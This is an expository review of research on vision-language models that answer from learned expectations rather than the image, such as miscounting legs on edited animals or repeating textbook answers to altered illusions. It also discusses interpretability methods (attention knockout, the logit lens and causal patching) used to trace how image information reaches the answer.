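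A high bias rate can include miscounts. Many edits add or remove a single part, so the usual number differs from the correct one by one. A model that miscounted these images by one, too high as often as too low, would give the usual number in half of its mistakes.

### Familiar subjects with an extra or missing part

Vo and colleagues tested five VLMs on VLMBias, a set of 1,392 images from seven domains. Image generators added a leg to each animal in pictures of 91 animals and changed the logos in photographs of cars and shoes, and people discarded the unclear results. Computer programs drew the other images. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

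| Domain | Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12 |
| Logos | Different number of stripes, circles or other elements | 6.13 |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26 |
| Optical illusions | Usual answer wrong in half of the images | 50.87 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 |

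The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They correctly answered every question about a smaller set of 66 unedited images. On VLMBias, their accuracy averaged 17.05% and their bias rate 75.70%. The optical illusions raise the average accuracy, because half of them are in their original form, where the usual answer is correct. Without the illusions, average accuracy is 11.4%.

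The game board results are the clearest evidence that a model can answer correctly without counting. The models always gave the right number of lines for ordinary Go boards, which have 19 in each direction, but never for boards edited to have one more or one fewer. A model that counted that many lines, even badly, would make some mistakes on ordinary boards and get some edited ones right. These models must have recognized the game and recalled the size of its board.

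The patterned grids are different because Vo and colleagues invented them, so the models had no usual answer to recall. Even so, 43% of the answers matched the pattern in the surrounding cells instead of the cell in question. An expectation can come from the image itself, so not every failure on an unusual image is due to a language prior.

Alzahrani and colleagues designed CounterCount to make the counting easier. Its 554 pairs of images mostly involve small numbers, and the images in each pair differ only in one marked region. People saw each image for a few seconds, and the majority vote of 25 people per image was correct on 97.5% of the edited ones. Individuals may have done somewhat worse.

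The 16 VLMs got only about half of the edited images right, and 77% of their wrong answers were the usual number. Each question had four options, so if the models had chosen evenly among the three wrong ones, only about a third of their wrong answers would have been the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest models in the study, fell from 96.9% on ordinary images to 47.5% on edited ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on the edited images. These results are without extended reasoning. Turning it on for four open models raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on average.

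CounterCount also supports the conclusion from the Go boards. On edited images, accuracy was 69% when the correct number was two and 20% when it was seven or more. On ordinary images, accuracy did not fall this way as the numbers grew, which is hard to explain if the models were counting in both cases.

Models gave the usual number much more often when an edit removed parts (64–67% of answers) than when it added them (22–36%). Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook. It is also fairly sensible to answer "four" for a dog with three visible legs, because in most photographs of this kind the fourth leg is hidden behind another. Edits that add parts are the better test, because a model has no similar reason to answer "four" when five legs are visible.

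### What triggers the usual answer

Vo and colleagues suspected that the background helps a model recognize the subject and so prompts the usual answer. When they removed the backgrounds from the photographs and removed or changed those in the drawings, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%. The background doesn't show the number of legs or stripes, so its effect on the answer is what the cue hypothesis predicts.

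The bias rate fell further, by almost 41 points to 35.12%, so about half of the answers that stopped following the prior must have become other mistakes. Weakening the cue made the models recall the usual number less often, but they often couldn't produce the right one.

The cue may not account for all of the 21 points. A leg is also easier to find against a blank background, which might help a model count even if it had no expectation. Vo and colleagues could have checked this by removing the background from images of objects that have no usual number.

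Alzahrani and colleagues made the subject harder to recognize by blurring everything, including the rest of the animal, except the parts to be counted. Accuracy on edited images rose by only 4.3 points. If recognizing the subject caused most of the errors, blurring it should have helped at least as much as removing the background. Better visibility may therefore explain a good part of the 21 points. However, the studies used different images and models, and a model can still recognize an animal from a sharp leg or feather.

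Words in the image also act as cues. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the edited images, accuracy fell by another two to six points, though the rest of each image was the same.

### Poor perception

A model may give the usual answer because it can't see the altered detail, even if it answered correctly for the ordinary image.

Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the models' image encoders that reached 95% accuracy on leg counting, so the encoders do represent the extra leg, though the language model may not use it. Alzahrani and colleagues found that the final token attended more to the marked parts when the answer was correct, by 35% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20% in Gemma-3-4B. Artificially increasing this attention raised the accuracy of 14 open models by 3.3 points on average. They chose the best of 12 settings for each model, so this gain is an upper limit,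 and some of it may be luck. Too little attention to the right place seems to explain only a small part of the problem.

Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026) used a better-controlled task in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*. Programmers draw UML class diagrams to show how categories in a program relate. For example, an arrow from "Dog" to "Animal" can mean that a dog is a kind of animal. Reversing the arrow changes the correct answer without changing the words or the layout. The reversed diagram also looks as ordinary as the original, so the objection that edited photographs look unnatural doesn't apply.

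Eight open models averaged about 69% accuracy on diagrams with the expected arrows and 36% on diagrams with reversed arrows. Guessing between true and false would give about 50%, so the score on reversed arrows shows that the models were answering from what the names led them to expect, not just failing to see the arrows.

To test perception separately, the researchers replaced the names with initials, so that "Dog" became "D" and there was nothing to recall. They selected the four models that read at least 95% of the labels and got the arrows right at least half the time. Reversing the arrow lowered these models' accuracy by 32.9 points, almost the same as the 33.5 points for all eight. A model could meet the arrow requirement by guessing, but doubling the diagrams' width and height didn't shrink the drop either.

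GPT-5.4, by contrast, scored 90.7% with the expected arrows and 91.1% with reversed ones, so the visual detail did determine its answers. With three categories and all the arrows reversed, it still scored 86.1%, while GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 98.0% to 65.4%. The prompts explained the notation and told the models to ignore what they knew about the names. A strong prior therefore doesn't always override the image, at least when the image is simple and the instructions are clear.

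Enlarging only the relevant detail is another way to make perception easier. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, did this with PriVE-Bench, which has 1,469 edited examples covering missing parts of objects, counting, fashion, everyday products and brain scans. In the brain scans, they copied the tumor region from one type of MRI image into another, and the model had to notice that it didn't match the surrounding tissue. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the edited ones, where 51.3% of its answers followed its prior expectations.

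The researchers then supplied a cropped or magnified view of the altered region. The more helpful view raised accuracy by 11.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 points for GPT-5, so poor visibility had caused some of their mistakes. For six open models, the better view changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. These models may have been unable to read even the enlarged detail, or may have read it and followed the prior anyway. PriVE-Bench can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no counterpart to the initials in the UML test.

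In VLMBias, o4-mini could run code to crop and magnify images, but it used its tools on only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by just 1.9 points.

### Altered optical illusions

Many websites explain famous illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles look different in size because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. A VLM may output that the two circles are equal because it compared them, or because it recognized the figure and reproduced the explanation.

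*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities with four versions of each of 27 illusions. In one illusion, the original shows two equal circles and the altered version shows two circles that differ in size. The two controls show the same pairs without the surrounding circles that cause the illusion. The researchers asked each model whether the two targets were the same and whether they were different, and counted a result as correct only if both answers were. The table gives the percentages for four of the 15 models.

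| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9 | 15.6 | 89.3 | 24.2 |

GPT-5 almost always gave the textbook answer, whether or not it was true of the image. Poor perception explains only about half of its errors. In the controls, which left out the surrounding pattern, GPT-5 missed about half of the real differences, and adding the pattern lowered its accuracy by another 48 points. Poor perception could explain nearly all of Qwen3-VL-32B's errors, because the model did almost as badly on the altered controls as on the altered illusions.

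Sun, Li and colleagues express this comparison as a ratio:

R = (drop in accuracy from original to altered illusions) / (drop from original to altered controls)

For GPT-5, R is 87.3/44.3 = 1.97, which the paper interprets as memory overriding vision. All the Qwen models have values below 1, which the paper interprets as a sign of limited visual processing. Claude Opus 4.1 has a value of 1.01, and the paper describes its memory and perception as competing.

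The paper also concludes that Claude Haiku 4.5 relies mainly on the current image, since its accuracy was slightly higher on the altered illusions than on the originals. This doesn't follow, because a model that said "different" about half the time, regardless of the image, could also score near 50% on both. R has the same weakness, because it depends only on the sizes of the drops and can be low for a model that responds to neither version.

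A similar problem affects their test of instructions. When they told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its accuracy rose by 64 points on altered size illusions but fell by 84 on the originals. They interpret the gain as evidence that memory had suppressed a visual ability, but GPT-5 may simply have switched from nearly always answering "same" to usually answering "different".

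Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, avoided this difficulty by adding reversed illusions. The study used new drawings of 25 illusions and tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Swapping the arrowheads makes the other line look longer. A model that always prefers the top line will then choose the illusory side in half of the cases, so

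D = answers naming the illusory side / all answers naming a side

is 0.5 for such a model and higher only if the answers follow the arrowheads.

Both models did well when asked which line was actually longer. Sonnet 5.5 gave the illusory answer in less than 1% of cases. Haiku 5.5 gave it in 13% of cases without extended reasoning and 3% with it. When one line in a control drawing was 10% longer, Sonnet 5.5 chose it at least 99% of the time. The newest models in these studies can evidently judge such images.

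When Watanabe asked which line looked longer, the illusory answers returned, even when the prompt had just stated that the lines were equal. D was then 0.85 for Sonnet 5.5 with extended reasoning. Its answers must have depended on visual detail, because the name of the illusion doesn't reveal which line has which arrowheads. The model may still have combined this detail with text about what people usually report. Watanabe notes that the data can't distinguish this from a bias in the model's own perception.

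Five figures gave the opposite result. In the Kanizsa figure, three notched discs suggest the corners of a triangle that isn't there. Turning the notches outward removes the illusion, but the models still reported a triangle in 90–100% of cases. They also called the Fraser spiral a spiral after Watanabe had removed the twist that makes its circles look like one. These images acted almost entirely as cues, since the overall shape prompted the famous answer and the detail that should have decided it had no effect. The same models therefore used images as evidence for some illusions and as cues for others.

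In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that can't come from a remembered explanation. They used a little-known figure in which a short sloping line points to the top dot in a column of eleven. When people were asked which dot the line would hit if extended, they chose a lower one, between the fourth and fifth on average. Five VLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 Instant, erred in the same direction and chose the top dot in only 2 of 299 trials. In a separate test, none of four VLMs could name the figure.

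A probe on Qwen2.5-VL-32B's image encoder found the correct dot with an average error of 0.61 dots, while the model's answers, counted from the top, were off by more than four. The logit lens showed the correct digit, "1", becoming the most likely around layers 35 to 45 of the language model, with a probability of 40–50%, before "5" replaced it in later layers. The researchers conclude that the late layers overwrite a correct visual judgment.

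This is plausible, but they analyzed only one image this way, and its correct answer is the first dot. The digit "1" could lead in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to the line, and a number near the middle of the column is a natural guess for a model that can't extend the line. Watanabe and colleagues recommend using figures whose correct dot is in the middle of the column, which would test both possibilities.

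### Images that override what the model knows

In other experiments, the models rely on the image too much. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) created images that contradict VLMs' stored knowledge of how familiar things look, and found that the images often override this knowledge. Ortu and colleagues (2025) also studied such conflicts in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*.

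*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested whether five models could state what is usually true while looking at an edited image that contradicted it. Their accuracy ranged from 17.7% to 55.7%, compared with 86–96% when the image agreed with the usual fact or when the question was about the image itself. The errors occurred because the models reported what they saw. With contradictory images, the larger model recalled the usual fact more often than the smaller one for both Qwen-VL (55.7% against 17.7%) and PaliGemma (44.6% against 32.4%).

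The cue hypothesis can't explain this result. If the edited image only called up the usual fact, the models would have answered these questions correctly.

The conflict with VLMBias probably arises because some attributes are much easier to read from an image than others. When Du and colleagues recolored an object in a photograph, most answers about its color changed. An extra leg or stripe, however, covers few patches and matters only if the model counts accurately. A model could rely on the image whenever the visual signal is clear and fall back on its prior otherwise.

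Two of these studies also intervened in the models' internal states. Golovanevsky and colleagues built steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's states as it runs, and used them to control whether the model answered from the image or from memory. This is useful because it changes how much the model relies on each without changing the image or the question. But steering toward the image can only help if the model has represented the detail correctly.

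*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* used causal patching, replacing the states of one run with those of another, one layer at a time. The effects suggest that visual information is present before the recalled fact. The answer shifted sharply in the late layers of some models and gradually across many layers in others.

### When the expected answer is reasonable

Pumas with five legs are extremely rare, so a model with an unclear view of the legs should answer "four". As in the ostrich example, a biased answer alone doesn't prove that the model ignored the image.

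The high human accuracy on CounterCount shows that the images are clear to people, but they may be less clear to a VLM's image encoder. On VLMBias, people under time pressure scored from about 45% to 96%, so some of its images are hard for people too.

A better control changes what the model should expect. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were altered and added, "Count only what you actually see." Accuracy on edited images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. A model that weighs its evidence sensibly should do better. If the warning makes the usual and edited numbers equally likely in advance, even weak visual evidence, five times more likely under the edited number than under the usual one, would give the edited number a probability of 5/6, or 83%. So on many images, the models either got almost no useful evidence about the number or didn't adjust their expectations when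 warned.

Vo and colleagues also put examples of altered animals, such as pumas with five legs, in the prompt. This didn't help, and some models' responses included doubts about whether the examples were valid. Prompting the models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped only slightly.

Vo and colleagues also asked, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly for all of the original images but only 25% of the edited ones. This result is harder to interpret, because the correct answer was always "yes" for the originals and "no" for the edited images. A model that tends to say "yes" would show the same pattern without any knowledge of animals. Alzahrani and colleagues left yes-or-no questions out of CounterCount for this reason.

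### Text that contradicts the image

An image may also conflict with a statement in the user's prompt, rather than with what the model learned in training, as in the cases above. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, measured how often VLMs follow the text when it is relevant but disagrees with the image. Most of the models did so more than half the time. Open models followed the text more than commercial ones, even when they did equally well on standard visual questions. Claude Sonnet was the most robust model in the study.

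A model can have good reason to follow the text over the image. A user who writes that a blurry photograph shows a wolf, for example, may know something that the image doesn't reveal. It is more serious if a model follows clearly false text as readily as true text, and Deng and colleagues report that some models distinguish poorly between the two.

PriVE-Bench's prompts include the usual fact before the question, so a model that gives the usual answer may be following the prompt as well as its prior. CounterCount and VLMBias use neutral questions, so biased answers are easier to attribute to what the model learned.

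Watanabe also included a false statement in the prompt, saying that one line was slightly longer than the other, and then asked which one looked longer. When the drawing showed two equal lines without arrowheads, 84% of Sonnet 5.5's answers that picked a side agreed with the prompt. In the illusions, the prompt always described the line that should look shorter as the longer one, and most answers that picked a side followed the illusion instead.

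## Blocking attention between image and text

Editing an image can show that a visual detail did not change the answer, but not where in the network the model lost that detail. Since only attention moves information between token positions, researchers have tried to trace the information by blocking attention between groups of tokens, a method called attention knockout.

Two studies that blocked attention in LLaVA models reached different conclusions about how the final token gets information about an object. Neo and colleagues concluded that it reads the information directly from the visual tokens. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the information first enters the question's tokens and that the final token reads it from there.

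### How to cut a link

In each layer, the attention weights are

weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions, d is the length of the vectors that produce the scores, and M is the mask. Knockout changes only the mask. For position p reading position q, it becomes

M[p, q] = −∞ if q comes after p, or if p is in the target set and q is in the source set

M[p, q] = 0 otherwise

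The experimenter stops the final token from attending to the image by putting the final token in the target set and all the visual tokens in the source set. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero and rescales the other weights to add up to one, so knockout also strengthens the remaining inputs. Suppose the final token gives 10% of its attention to the image, 60% to the question and 30% to the rest of the text. Blocking the image raises the question's share to 0.60/0.90 = 67% and the other text's share to 33%.

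Blocking a single layer may have little effect, because a token can get the same information in the next layer. Most studies therefore block several layers at once. Knockout also can't remove information that the question's tokens have already picked up from the image, such as the number of legs. The implementation in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) keeps every state that the model computed before the block began.

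A large drop in accuracy shows that the model needed the link, or at least that losing it disrupted the model's answers. A small drop is harder to interpret because, as Salazar and colleagues point out, knockout tests whether a model can answer without a link, not whether it normally uses that link.

### Reading an object from its visual tokens

Neo and colleagues also ablated the roughly 33 visual tokens at and around an object in two tasks other than description. When they asked LLaVA-1.5 whether the object was in the image, its answer switched from "yes" to "no" in 51% of cases. On 100 handwritten questions, such as "What is on the bed?", 87% of its correct answers became wrong.

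Replacing 40 random tokens changed at most 2% of the answers. Replacing the 40 tokens that a standard attribution method ranked most important changed 36–50%, so the object's location was a better guide than the attribution scores to which tokens the model needed.

Neo and colleagues also used the logit lens to show that visual tokens come to resemble words as they pass through the language model. They examined 170 photographs with large objects. At the best layer for each photograph, which was about layer 26 of 33 on average, about 24% of the object's tokens decoded to its name. In Qwen2-VL-2B, only 6.5% did. Some tokens decoded to finer details, such as the diamond pattern on a sweater.

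In a picture of apples, however, numbers appeared at tokens in the background. Replacing these tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared afterwards. Neo and colleagues suspect that the language model itself produced the numbers. A number at a visual token is therefore not good evidence that the model counted anything in that part of the image.

In the knockout experiment, Neo and colleagues used the 100 questions again and blocked attention in about ten layers at a time. Blocking attention from the final token to the object's tokens and their immediate neighbors had no effect in layers 1–10 but reduced performance by 18% in layers 15–24. Blocking attention to the rest of the image had the largest effect in layers 1–10, where it reduced performance by 12%. They infer that the model takes in the general context in the early layers and extracts information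 about the object in the middle to late layers.

They also tested an earlier suggestion that the model collects a summary of the image in the last row of visual tokens. Blocking that row's attention to the rest of the image had no effect.

When Neo and colleagues blocked the final token from attending to the object's tokens and their immediate neighbors in every layer, the model lost 33% of its performance. Replacing the same tokens had made it lose 87% of its correct answers. On many of these questions, the model needed the object's tokens but could manage without a direct link from them to the final token, so the information must have been able to reach the answer through other tokens. The experiment couldn't show whether it passed through the question's tokens, because Neo and colleagues never blocked those from attending to the image.

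### Two stages of reading by the question's tokens

Zhang and colleagues did block this link. They used six types of question from GQA, a set of questions about photographs. For example, some of the questions ask whether a door is made of wood or metal, which part of the image a dog is in, or what a bike and a dog have in common. They measured the effect of each block as

change = 100 × (p₂ − p₁) / p₁

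where p₁ is the normal probability of the model's answer and p₂ is its probability with the link blocked. The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, with nine layers blocked at a time.

Blocking the final token's attention to the image barely changed the answer's probability, apart from a slight drop on questions about where an object is. Blocking its attention to the question lowered that probability by up to about 30% on questions about an object's attributes, mainly in the middle layers.

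Blocking attention between the question and the image had the largest effect. The probability fell by about 60% on average when the block was centered on layers 0 to 4. Blocking around layer 10 also lowered it, by about 21% on four types of question and by less on those that require comparison or logic.

Zhang and colleagues then blocked the image patches that show the objects in the question separately from the other patches. Blocking the other patches caused most of the early drop, while blocking the objects' patches caused most of the drop around layer 10. They conclude that information from the whole image reaches the question's tokens first, followed by information from the objects that matter for the question. The result passes from the question's tokens to the final token in the middle layers. At about that point, the probability of the correct answer at the final token, measured with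 the logit lens, rises from nearly zero to 20–70%.

The evidence is weaker for the early stage than for the later one. The other patches usually far outnumber the objects' patches, so blocking them in the first layers leaves the question's tokens with a very unusual mix of inputs, which could cause some of the 60% drop. The early drop was also smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Replacing the other patches with average tokens, as Neo and colleagues did for objects, would show whether the drop comes from missing information about the scene.

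Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. This makes sense for tracing how a model reaches a correct answer, but the results don't describe what happens when a model is shown a puma with five legs and answers "four". The filter also keeps questions that the model could have guessed. Most doors are made of wood, for example, and a model has an even chance on a yes-or-no question. If an answer never depended on the image, blocking the image can't change its probability much, which may partly explain why some question types showed smaller drops.

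### Why the two studies disagree

The table shows the main results of the two studies. Neo and colleagues report effects as drops in performance on the correct answer, and Zhang and colleagues report them as drops in probability.

| Study | Reader | What it can't read | Blocked layers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | Final token | Object and immediate neighbors | 15–24 | 18% |
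| Neo and colleagues | Final token | Object and immediate neighbors | All | 33% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Final token | Whole image | Any nine | Almost none for most questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Final token | Question | Middle | Up to about 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Question | Whole image | Around 0–4 | About 60% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Question | Whole image | Around 10 | About 21% for four of six types |

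The difference in measures doesn't explain the conflict. A model can still give the same answer after that answer's probability falls by 18%, from 0.90 to 0.74, so a loss of correct answers usually means a larger change inside the model. Yet Neo and colleagues found the larger effect from blocking the direct link.

The wording of the questions is a more likely explanation. "What is on the bed?" doesn't name the object the model has to find, so no token in the question is an obvious place to store information about it. The GQA questions name the objects and often list possible answers, as in "wood or metal". A token for "door" or "wood" can take in information from the relevant part of the image before the final token uses it. Salazar and colleagues, who swapped internal states instead of blocking links, found that models have both routes and the task affects which one they use.

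*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a result closer to that of Zhang and colleagues. The experiment prevented all tokens after the image from attending to the object's tokens. In LLaVA models, this reduced performance when applied in the early to middle layers but had little effect in later ones. We'd expect this if the question's tokens receive information about the object early and retain it.

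### What the prompt's tokens retain

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, tested how much information about an image the prompt's tokens contain. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs. Then they blocked every token of the answer from attending to the image, so that visual information could reach the answer only through the prompt.

The model still described the photographs, but with less detail and more mistakes. It mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel under it, and it described a uniformed man's white cap as black. Kaduri and colleagues had a language model list the objects in the normal and altered descriptions and compare the lists. The score is 1 if the lists match, but inconsistencies in the comparison kept it at about 0.8 even when a block had hardly any effect. The average score was 0.4 when the model had no direct access to the image.

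When Kaduri and colleagues instead blocked the prompt's tokens from attending to the image, the score fell to zero, and the model responded that it couldn't see images. They take this to confirm that the prompt's tokens hold a compressed version of the image. But the answer's tokens could still attend to the whole image, so the model may have needed the prompt's tokens only to detect that there was an image to describe.

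A further experiment shows more clearly what these tokens contain. The model processed an image with the prompt "describe the image" and then answered yes-or-no questions using only some of the resulting internal states. In one condition, it had only the states of the prompt's tokens. In another, it also had the states of the 5% of visual tokens that had received the most attention. The table gives its accuracy in percent; guessing would give 50%.

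| Question about | Full image | Prompt's tokens only | Prompt's tokens and 5% of visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 81.7 | 46.7 | 85.0 |
| Color | 86.7 | 46.7 | 80.0 |
| Position | 80.0 | 53.3 | 68.3 |
| Type of scene | 83.5 | 73.5 | 83.0 |
| Artwork | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.7 |
| Celebrity | 83.2 | 70.0 | 79.4 |

The states of the prompt's tokens retained some information about who or what was in the picture, but nothing useful about numbers or colors. That identity information is what a model needs to use an image as a cue for text. A model that received only these states for a picture of a three-legged ostrich might recognize the ostrich but would have to recall how many legs ostriches have.

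However, the prompt in this experiment didn't mention numbers or colors. The drop that Zhang and colleagues found around layer 10 suggests that the tokens of a more specific question take in more specific information. The tokens of a question about legs might therefore contain the number of legs, but Kaduri and colleagues didn't test this.

They also found that the model could get most of the information it needed from the image in the middle layers. When they let other tokens attend to the image only in layers 20–40 of 80, the model's descriptions scored about as well as they did without blocking.

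### Videos and answer options

In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) extended knockout to video. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B to choose which of two Italian descriptions matched a video, shown as 16 frames. The incorrect description differed in a single detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path. There were 1,600 pairs about space, 1,600 about causes and 1,600 about time.

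To score a pair, Testa and colleagues placed each description in the position of the response and added up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

Δ = log P(correct description) − log P(incorrect description)

The model is right if Δ is positive. They then blocked attention from different parts of the text to the video in all layers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the pairs about space and causes.

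| Part that can't read the video | Qwen, space | Qwen, causes | LLaVA, space | LLaVA, causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Option A | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| Option B | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
| Instruction and both options | −11.8 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
| Response | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |

Testa and colleagues conclude that the models connect the video to the text mainly at the answer options. The losses from blocking are large relative to what the video contributed. Qwen's accuracy on causes was 62% without the video and 81% with it, a gain of 19 points. Blocking the instruction and options from attending to the video removed 15.5 of those points. Across both models and both kinds of pair, this block removed 82–90% of the gain, even though the response could still attend to the video directly.

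The task format probably contributes to this. The instruction, "Choose the correct description", doesn't specify what to look for, so its tokens need little information from the video. The response repeats one of the options word for word, and the model can use what it stored when it first processed those words. A question without options might give a different result, as Neo and colleagues' experiment with objects suggests.

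Within the options, blocking the nouns was among the most damaging interventions, and verbs mattered more in the pairs about time. The scoring method is a problem for those pairs, however, because both models were right more than 70% of the time when they answered with the letter A or B, but only 43–44% when Testa and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences. Accuracy was especially low when the correct description used "while", at 13% for Qwen and 17% for LLaVA.

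These results also show a language prior. Without the video, both models did much better when the correct description contained "before" than when it contained "after". With the video, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 36% to 65% for "after" but fell from 75% to 40% for "before", and Qwen's changed in the same directions. If the models had used the order of events in the video as evidence, accuracy should have risen for both words. Assuming that the incorrect descriptions mostly swap the two words, as in the study's example, the video seems to have made "after" more likely whether or not it was correct.

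### Compensating for weak visual features

Links between visual tokens can matter too, and here a small effect can be particularly misleading. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied how LLaVA models identify parts of people and animals, such as a cat's ear. They applied the logit lens to the patches that show the part and looked up the rank of its name:

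score = 1 − log(rank) / log(size of the vocabulary)

The models averaged about 80% or more on a test of 2,840 parts in 567 images. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a score of 80% means the name is roughly the eighth most likely word.

Takishita and colleagues then stopped the part's patches from attending to the rest of the image. Blocking this attention only in the language model barely lowered the score. Blocking it in both the image encoder and the language model lowered the score a lot, so the patches did need their surroundings. Blocking it only in the encoder lowered the score much less than blocking it in both, because the language model had connected the patches to their surroundings when the encoder couldn't.

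Larger language models could make up for more of the blocked encoder layers. When Takishita and colleagues blocked the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, LLaVA-1.5-13B recovered fully, but the smaller models didn't. None of the models could completely replace the encoder's early layers, which extract simpler visual features.

The logit lens measures what the visual tokens contain, not the model's answers, so this result doesn't show that the answers would have recovered too. The language model might have recovered the information by combining visual details from several patches, or by relying on its knowledge of which body part is usually at the back of a cat. Repeating the test on animals with unusual parts could help separate these explanations.

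### Attention weights and dropped tokens

Some results seem to suggest that VLMs hardly use their images. In Kaduri and colleagues' experiment, the prompt's tokens made up less than 5% of all tokens but received more than 60% of the attention from the answer's tokens. The image's share of that attention dropped sharply after the first few layers.

But much of the information the answer's tokens got from the prompt had come from the image. An answer can therefore depend entirely on the image even when the visual tokens receive a low share of attention. The share also leaves out the vector that each attention weight multiplies. A visual token with a weight of 0.02 and a vector of length 50 adds as much as a text token with a weight of 0.50 and a vector of length 2. High attention doesn't guarantee influence either. Amara and colleagues found that LLaVA models attended mostly to the image but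 followed text that contradicted it.

Other studies remove visual tokens and find the model does just as well. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* scored each visual token in LLaVA-1.5-7B by its highest attention value with any text token, averaged over the layers. Blocking the text from attending to the lowest-scoring 90% hardly changed performance, but blocking the top 10% lowered performance on TextVQA, which asks about printed words in photographs, by more than half.

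So the model could ignore most of the image's tokens but not most of its information. Blocking 90% of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens leaves about 58. The objects in Neo and colleagues' experiment took up about 13 tokens, or 33 with their neighbors, so 58 can cover the object a question is about, as long as attention selects the right ones. The damage was smaller for questions about medium-sized and large objects, perhaps because other tokens still showed enough of the object.

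The blocked tokens may also have contributed indirectly. The encoder had already mixed information from across the image, and in this experiment the other visual tokens could still attend to the blocked ones inside the language model. Pruning differs from masking because it removes tokens from the sequence, so no other token can attend to them afterward.

Blocking some tokens can improve the model's answers. In one case, LLaVA-1.5 misread a sign as "Burry" but gave the correct answer, "Metrolink", after the experimenters blocked the distracting regions. When they tried several masks on each image and counted the image as correct if any mask produced a correct answer, accuracy on CountBench rose from 47.0% to 50.3%. This is an upper limit, because several attempts also give the model more chances to be right by luck.

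Zhang and colleagues deleted all the visual tokens for the last 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B. Accuracy stayed the same, and running time fell by about 40%. Before those layers, the text tokens already contained the information the model needed from the image.

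## Probing and swapping internal states

If blocking a link doesn't make a model's answers worse, the model may never have used that link, or it may have switched to another one. Causal patching avoids this ambiguity by leaving every link open and changing the information that passes through it. Salazar and colleagues used it to test whether VLMs normally use the direct pathway, from the visual tokens to the final token, or the text-mediated pathway, which runs through the question's tokens.

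### Causal patching and the restoration score

Causal patching needs two pictures and one question. Suppose the first picture shows a circle, the second shows a square, and the question is "What is the shape of the object in the image?" The experimenter runs the model on both pictures and stores its internal states. The experimenter then runs the model on the circle again, but at a chosen layer replaces the states of some tokens with the same tokens' states from the square run. The model completes the rest of the computation as usual. If the answer changes to "square", the inserted states contained information about the shape, and the model used it.

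A swap can also raise the probability of "square" without changing the answer. The restoration score measures how far the probability moves:

restoration score = (pₛ − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of "square" with the first and second pictures, and pₛ is its probability with the first picture after the swap. For example, suppose p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.92. If swapping the visual tokens raises the probability to 0.83, the score is 0.81/0.90 = 0.90. If swapping the text tokens leaves it at 0.02, the score is 0. Salazar and colleagues set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1.

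The effect of swapping states in a single layer can disappear in later layers. If the text tokens receive the states for the square at layer 10, they may take in information about the circle again from the visual tokens at layer 11. Salazar and colleagues therefore also swapped the text tokens' states in every layer, so that the text tokens contained the square throughout while the visual tokens contained the circle. The model's answer then shows which of the two conflicting sources the final token relies on.

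### Two pathways for three tasks

Salazar and colleagues studied three tasks: recognition (saying what an object is), relations (saying where one object is relative to another), and localization (saying where an object is in the picture). Each task had 400 drawings of colored shapes and a set of photographs. For recognition in photographs, they used Neo and colleagues' questions, most of which ask what a person is holding. For the other two tasks, they paired each picture with its mirror image, which swapped "left" and "right" in the correct answer.

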